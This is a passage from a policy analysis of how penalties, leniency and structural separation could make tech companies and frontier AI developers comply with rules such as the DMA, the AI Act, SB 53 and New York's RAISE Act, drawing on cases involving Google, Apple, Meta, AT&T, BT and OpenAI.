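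These are well-known cases involving some of the world's largest companies, and nobody knows what each company would have done without the penalty. When a company complies because of a threatened penalty, the public may never hear of it, which makes periodic payments look less effective than they are. But companies sometimes change quickly without such payments, as Apple did in the United States within days of the contempt ruling.

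The cases show that a large company may pay daily penalties for weeks or months without giving way, so a regulator cannot assume that such penalties will end a breach. Companies can also meet an order exactly and leave a closely related problem in place, as Google did in 2020 and Apple did in the Netherlands with a judge's permission. Apple and Meta also changed their European terms in 2025 when daily penalties became possible, which fits the idea that the threat affects when companies change their terms more than how much they concede.

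### What the laws allow

Most laws that apply to frontier developers have no daily penalty for breaching their main safety duties. The last column of the table shows how long a company earning $185 million a day would take to earn each maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum one-off fine | Periodic payments | Maximum fine in earning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 4% of worldwide yearly turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | None in the GDPR itself, though some national laws add them | About 15 days |
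| DMA | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for some repeat breaches | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | About 37 days, or 73 for a repeat |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No clear power | About 11 days |
| AI Act, systems built on the provider's own model | 3% for most breaches, 7% for banned practices | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | About 11 days, or 26 for banned practices |
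| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | None | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Reportedly $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures | About 8 minutes, then 23 |

The AI Act leaves it unclear whether the European Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access to a model. The article mentions a "periodic penalty payment" only once, in a sentence about how to set the amount. It does not give the Commission the power to impose one, and its paragraph on appeals mentions only fines.

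In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to give the AI Office an explicit power to impose daily penalties, but only over AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. The amendment left Article 101 unchanged. The new power covers systems made by the same company as their underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI built into very large platforms. The new Article 75c lists seven things the AI Office can enforce this way, including information requests, inspections and companies' binding commitments.

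The most natural reading is that the AI Office could charge OpenAI by the day if ChatGPT broke the rules on labelling AI-generated content, but not if OpenAI failed to assess the severe risks of ChatGPT's underlying model. CADE Project's summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, correctly lists periodic payments among the AI Office's new powers, but readers could easily miss this distinction.

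The Commission could argue that the stray words in Article 101 imply a power, but Norway's experience suggests this would be risky. Although the Norwegian board's ruling does not bind EU courts, a developer would surely raise the same objection and might get its money back years later.

In place of penalty payments, the Commission can fine a provider again for ignoring a requested measure or restrict a model's access to the market. A restriction would cost a developer more per day than any penalty payment, but it would also cut off the developer's customers, so the Commission is unlikely to use it over a late document or a thin risk assessment. Lawmakers could create an option between a fine and a restriction by extending the power in Article 75c to models.

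### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the company took in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation in about eight minutes. New York's charge for failing to file disclosures, as reported in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, would total $365,000 over a year, which is less than three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

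Comparing penalties with revenue exaggerates the problem, because a company does not gain its whole revenue by breaking one rule. If a developer saves $100,000 in staff time by not writing a transparency report, a $1 million penalty is a good reason to write it. But the developer in the earlier example gained $300 million by skipping an evaluation, and California would have to prove 300 separate violations to cancel out that gain with maximum penalties of $1 million each.

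New York's legislature had wanted penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final amounts are $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The tripling for later violations is still an improvement on SB 53, whose maximum does not rise for repeat offenders, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Skadden also notes that courts can issue injunctions under the New York law. A developer that disobeyed one would risk contempt of court, which could cost it far more than $3 million.

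Fines based on turnover track a company's size with a delay. Article 101 uses turnover from the previous financial year, so if a developer's revenue triples in a year, a maximum fine of 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's.

### When penalties make silence pay

Heavy penalties give companies a reason to hide breaches. This matters little when payments start after an order, because the regulator already knows about the breach. It matters more if a penalty runs from the original deadline, as it would for the marketplace that fails its check.

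Suppose a developer discovers that it has missed a required test for 50 days, at a penalty of $1 million a day. Reporting would cost it $50 million. It thinks that if it keeps quiet, there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator will find out on day 200 and charge it $200 million, so silence would cost $40 million on average. If the regulator waives 90% of the penalty for companies that report themselves, reporting costs only $5 million and becomes the better choice.

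EU competition law has long used leniency against cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. The first member to confess can escape its fine entirely, so each member worries that another will confess first. A developer that skips a test on its own has no accomplice who might confess, so leniency will work better if employees can report safely and outside evaluators have regular access. Either could then report the skipped test before the company does.

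Leniency could also tempt a developer to break a rule, collect the profit and then confess. A regulator can prevent this by waiving only the punishment and taking back what the developer gained. It should also refuse leniency to a developer that reports only after the regulator has started asking questions, or that has not fixed the problem.

### Withheld products and trade threats

Companies can respond to expensive rules by keeping products out of Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in July 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until December. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay several features there, including its Apple Intelligence tools, and blamed the DMA. iPhone users in the EU got Apple Intelligence the following spring.

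A company's threat to leave the EU is more credible when the EU is a small part of its business, because the largest EU penalties depend on worldwide turnover. If a company earns 7% of its revenue in the EU, a daily penalty at the maximum of 5% of worldwide turnover would take about five-sevenths of its EU revenue. Unless its costs there were very low, it would do better to leave. But regulators have rarely come near the maximum, and Meta and Apple eventually launched the products they had held back. Some of the delay may have been compliance work, and some was probably bargaining.

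A penalty that drives an AI developer out of Europe could also leave Europeans facing the worst risks with less power to reduce them. If the developer withholds a chatbot from Europe, Europeans avoid some of its everyday risks, such as fraud or bad medical advice, but they are still exposed to a cyberattack by a model running in another country.

Washington has also threatened to retaliate. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December his trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. The Commission fined Google again in July 2026, so the threats did not stop enforcement. They may have reduced or delayed fines, but no public document shows whether they did.

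Trade threats are a reason to fix a penalty's rate and starting date in advance. If officials have to decide each month whether to fine an American company, each decision gives the US government another chance to object. A penalty that follows automatically from an order requires only one decision.

### Appeals and powers that regulators leave unused

Long appeals weaken a periodic penalty mainly when a court suspends the order behind it. Microsoft challenged its €899 million penalty for four years, but by then it was already complying. The delay weakened the penalty more in the Dutch case over Apple's commission, because the order was suspended from December 2021 to June 2025 and no payments built up while it was.

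Courts need the power to suspend orders, since regulators make mistakes and some changes are hard to reverse. A fairer compromise would let the payments build up in a blocked account during an appeal. The company would get the money back with interest if it won, as Meta would have deserved in Norway, and lose it if the order stood. A court could still pause the payments if the order itself threatened serious and irreversible damage.

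Regulators may also hesitate to use a power they have. The Commission waited more than two years after its 2004 order before it penalised Microsoft for disobeying it. ACM has twice put off enforcing its order on the commission Apple charges dating apps. It had reasons to wait for the Commission and the appeal court, but Apple has kept charging these apps a commission in the meantime.

An unused power can influence a company that expects the regulator to use it. Apple had good reason to take the Dutch threat seriously in January 2022, because ACM had announced the rate, ceiling and deadline beforehand and demanded the first payment nine days after Apple's inadequate proposal. Braithwaite's pyramid works only if the company believes the next step will come. That is easier to believe when an order already requires payments unless the company complies than when the regulator issues another warning.

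## Would structural separation help?

Audits and penalties make breaking a rule riskier, but a company that gets away with it still gains. Structural separation aims to remove that gain. If a company treats one business's customers badly to favour another of its businesses, putting the two businesses under different owners removes its reason to do so.

Structural separation works only when the motive for minimal compliance comes from combining two activities. The hypothetical marketplace withholds its export tool to keep its sellers, and any owner would have the same motive. Meta would still want users' data for advertising if it sold WhatsApp. Google's shopping auction is a better candidate for separation because Google ran the auction and also owned one of the bidders.

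### Three forms of separation

In a full divestiture, a company sells a business or hands it to shareholders as a new company. A ban on entering certain businesses keeps a company out of markets where it would have a conflict of interest. Functional separation leaves both businesses with one owner but gives one of them its own managers and staff incentives, and limits what it may tell the rest of the company.

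| Form | Example | Motive to favour the related business | What still needs policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full divestiture | AT&T's local telephone networks, 1984 | Gone, unless the companies merge again | The terms of the split and later mergers |
| Ban on entering a business | The rule that kept those networks out of long-distance calls | Gone while the ban lasts | The boundary and requests for exceptions |
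| Functional separation | BT's Openreach, from 2006 | Weaker, because the owner still profits | Budgets, information and daily decisions |

### The argument

The case for separation has three premises:

- Conduct rules leave the motive to evade them in place.
- Policing that motive costs more than removing it.
- There is a clean line between the activities, so a court can divide them without ruining either.

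Google's advertising business illustrates the first. Google supplies the software that websites use to fill their advertising space, runs the AdX exchange, which auctions that space, and owns tools that advertisers use to bid. AdX has charged about 20%, so Google keeps about $2 of a $10 sale and loses that fee if a rival exchange handles the sale. Google therefore has a reason to design the websites' software to favour AdX, while an independent owner of that software would have no such reason.

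Google acted on this motive in several ways. PPC Land reports that Google initially gave AdX first choice of the space. Publishers responded with header bidding, which offers the space to several exchanges at once. Google then let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own, so AdX could win by a penny. In 2019 Google stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. A rule against any one of these practices would have left Google free to try the next.

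The Department of Justice also relied on the second premise in its case against Google, arguing that conduct rules would require Google to act against its own economic interests and turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats". The separate case over Google's search monopoly provides some early support for this. About a year after the judge there imposed conduct rules, the two sides were back in court over what the rules required, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

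### AT&T, BT and Microsoft

In 1974 the US government sued AT&T, which owned most of the country's local telephone networks and the dominant long-distance service. A competitor such as MCI could reach customers only through AT&T's local lines, and AT&T had an incentive to connect it late or badly. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it split off its local networks into seven regional companies.

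The regional companies had no long-distance business to protect, and AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by 1996. The break-up was only part of the cause, because the settlement also required the regional companies to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. But the regional companies had much less reason to resist this duty than AT&T would have had.

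The AT&T case gives the second premise only partial support. The settlement banned the regional companies from selling long-distance calls or making equipment, to stop them from recreating the old conflict. Judge Harold Greene then spent 12 years deciding on exceptions, until Congress replaced the settlement in 1996. Some of the companies later merged, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

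Britain tried functional separation in 2005. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, avoided an inquiry that could have led to its break-up by promising to put its local network in a separate unit, Openreach. The unit had to supply BT's competitors with the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems. Competitors were using a few hundred thousand of BT's lines in late 2005 and more than five million by 2009. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, had also lowered the price of renting a line, so separation explains only part of the increase.

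Openreach still belonged to BT, and Ofcom concluded in 2016 that it had an incentive to favour BT, which controlled its spending. In March 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, though BT kept ownership. The same month Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused its contracts to cut the compensation it owed competitors for late installations. The breach took place in 2013 and 2014, seven years after the original separation began.

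In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its other software. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, partly because the judge had held no hearing on the remedy and had talked to reporters about the case. The court also questioned the third premise, noting that courts usually break up companies formed by mergers and that a company which has always operated as one is harder to divide. It upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but the government then gave up on a break-up and settled for conduct rules.

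### Google keeps its exchange and its browser

American judges have twice refused to break up Google. In 2025 Judge Mehta declined to make it sell its Chrome browser in the search case. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make it sell AdX, though she had found that Google illegally tied AdX to its software for websites. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts a third defeat, which puts the government's record in break-up cases against large technology companies at 0–3, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

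Brinkema called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed", according to Kirkwood's *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (2026). She instead ordered Google to connect its tools to competitors' tools, share data and stop favouring its own exchange. Montoya's critical account of the ruling, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026), lists the judge's main reasons. She thought that a sale would be too complex, that conduct rules could achieve the same result, and that the government had not found a committed buyer. She also gave little weight to evidence that Google had replaced old tactics with new ones.

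The lack of a buyer is a weak reason against a sale, because interested companies testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Complexity is a stronger reason, but Google should be easier to divide than Microsoft was, because it acquired the core of this business when it bought the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008. PPC Land reports that Google had studied turning its software for websites into a standalone product. This shows that Google took the idea seriously, though a sale might still have been difficult.

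Delay is another argument against a break-up. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months and push any sale well into 2028. Vasant (2026), in *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition*, expects the conduct rules to bring competition sooner. But the rules will last only six years, not the 15 the government had asked for, and Google will have the same motive to favour AdX when they end.

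The outcome of the search case could still change on appeal. The government and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge has urged the court to order a sale of Chrome.

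Europe has come closer to ordering a sale. In September 2025, the Commission fined Google over the same advertising business and ordered it to end its conflicts of interest (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). The Commission's preliminary view was that only a sale would end them. PPC Land reports that Google replied on the last permitted day, offering product changes and a trustee to monitor them for three years, but no sale.

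The Commission was still assessing that offer in September 2026. The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google’s ad tech* reports that several people behind the original complaint no longer expected a sale. Google's tools work as one global system, so it is unclear how a European order could separate one part. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the Commission has imposed structural remedies in only two earlier antitrust cases. Google has meanwhile benefited from the delay by keeping the whole business for more than a year after the order.

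### The DMA's unused power

The DMA gives the Commission a separate power to break up a gatekeeper for systematic non-compliance. Van den Boom and Podszun explain that the gatekeeper must have broken its duties systematically, which the Commission can assume after three non-compliance decisions in eight years, and must have maintained, strengthened or extended its position. After a market investigation, the Commission can then impose any behavioural or structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary. It can also temporarily ban the gatekeeper from buying certain companies. The gatekeeper can offer binding commitments to avoid the harshest remedies.

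The Commission has not used this power, and no gatekeeper has received three decisions. Google received its first two on the same day in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Apple and Meta have one each. The €2.95 billion fine does not count because it came under ordinary competition law.

A gatekeeper can slow this count by complying late. The case over Apple's browser choice screen, for example, added nothing to Apple's total. Van den Boom and Podszun want a formal finding of breach in such cases. That finding would count towards the three even if the Commission reduced or waived the fine, which would make the threat of a break-up more credible without requiring larger fines.

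### Separating the layers of AI

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman describe AI as a stack of layers: chips, cloud computing, models and the applications that use them. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and some operate in several layers. A cloud company that also builds models could charge competing developers more, give them worse access to scarce chips or learn about their plans from how much computing they order.

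Narechania and Sitaraman propose borrowing from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. One of their remedies is structural separation, which could bar a company that runs a large cloud service from owning a model developer. Their other remedies include a duty to serve all customers on equal terms and a publicly run alternative to private clouds.

The argument's first premise fits this market well, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell computing to developers that compete with their own models. The third premise is more doubtful. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud, trains models and builds them into its search engine, and engineers may get better results by designing these parts together. A simple ban would also miss partial ownership. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A law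 would have to limit such stakes, and companies could replace shares with exclusive contracts.

Separating the layers would mainly protect competition. A developer without a cloud business still earns more by releasing a model a month early, so it has the same reason to skip a safety test. Its reason might even be stronger, because an independent developer with large computing bills needs the sales, whereas Google can fund its AI research with advertising income during a delay.

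### Evaluators and release decisions

Two other kinds of separation are more relevant to safety. The first would keep evaluators independent of the developers they check. Choosing and paying evaluators through a regulator helps, but an evaluator could still want other work from the same developer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI evaluators could face a similar ban, which would also have to cover developers' investments in them.

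The second would take release decisions away from managers whose success depends on sales. OpenAI's restructuring is the most important example. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business since the business began, and the state attorneys general of Delaware and California had to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose when the company changed its form. On 28 October 2025 they let OpenAI turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, on several conditions:

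- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
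- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the company's board.

This is a weak form of functional separation. The conditions let all the other foundation directors sit on both boards, and the foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so it gained when the company did. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until the company had added safeguards. He would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is effective.

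OpenAI's history also shows that formal control can fail. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them holding shares they expected to sell, and Altman returned within five days. The dispute was not about a particular release, and the board explained its decision badly. Still, a committee that blocked a valuable model could face similar pressure from staff and investors.

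### Which kinds of evasion each form would cure

| Separation | Evasion it would reduce | Evasion it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies from model developers | Worse terms for competing developers | Skipped tests and late reports |
| Evaluators from developers | Lenient reports written to win more work | Withheld evidence |
| Release decisions from commercial managers | Rushed tests and convenient readings of a safety framework before a launch | Dangerous work before release, thin public reports |

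Independent release decisions could help in cases like the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. People with no stake in the launch might also have accepted OpenAI's narrow reading of its safety framework, but their agreement would have been better evidence that the reading was sincere than an internal advisory group's approval. The power to stop a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test.

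None of these forms of separation does much to reduce deadline gaming. A company that benefits when its duties start late will benefit no matter who checks its models. Disputes over separation can also cause new delays, as they have with Google's advertising business.

### What separation could damage

Safety staff often need to work closely with the people who train a model. They may have to change the training data, test unfinished versions and learn about problems that nobody has written down. If a law moved safety staff to another company, they would probably find faults later and have less influence over how developers fixed them.

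Some evidence of this drawback comes from Wall Street. Investment banks had pressed their research analysts to recommend the shares of companies that paid the banks for other services. A 2003 settlement with American regulators separated the analysts from the bankers and stopped the banks from tying analysts' pay to banking business. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that analysts at banks with such clients were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but that recommendations became less informative overall. Other rules changed at about the same time, so the separation may not have caused all of this.

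A developer could avoid much of the damage by keeping safety researchers beside the engineers and separating only the people who approve a release. Those people would need their own staff, direct access to test results, and a budget the company could not cut after an unwelcome decision. Openreach lacked such a budget for its first decade.

Splitting up developers could also intensify competition between them. If a court divided one frontier developer into two, each half would have another competitor that might skip tests to release first. Separating cloud businesses from model developers would not directly add a developer, but cheaper and fairer access to computing would make it easier for new ones to enter. Antitrust law usually aims to increase competition, but more competition can make it harder for AI developers to hold back voluntarily for safety. This is a good reason not to break up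 developers for safety alone, though it does not apply to independent evaluators or release committees.

Someone also has to enforce the separation, as Greene's court did for AT&T and Ofcom did for BT. At OpenAI, this falls largely to two attorneys general who have many other duties, and the public cannot see most of what they would need to check. The attorneys general could ask the committee to publish how many releases it reviewed each year, how many it delayed, and whether the company ever overruled or bypassed it. These figures would reveal few technical secrets, and a committee that approved every release on the requested date for several years would at least have to explain why.
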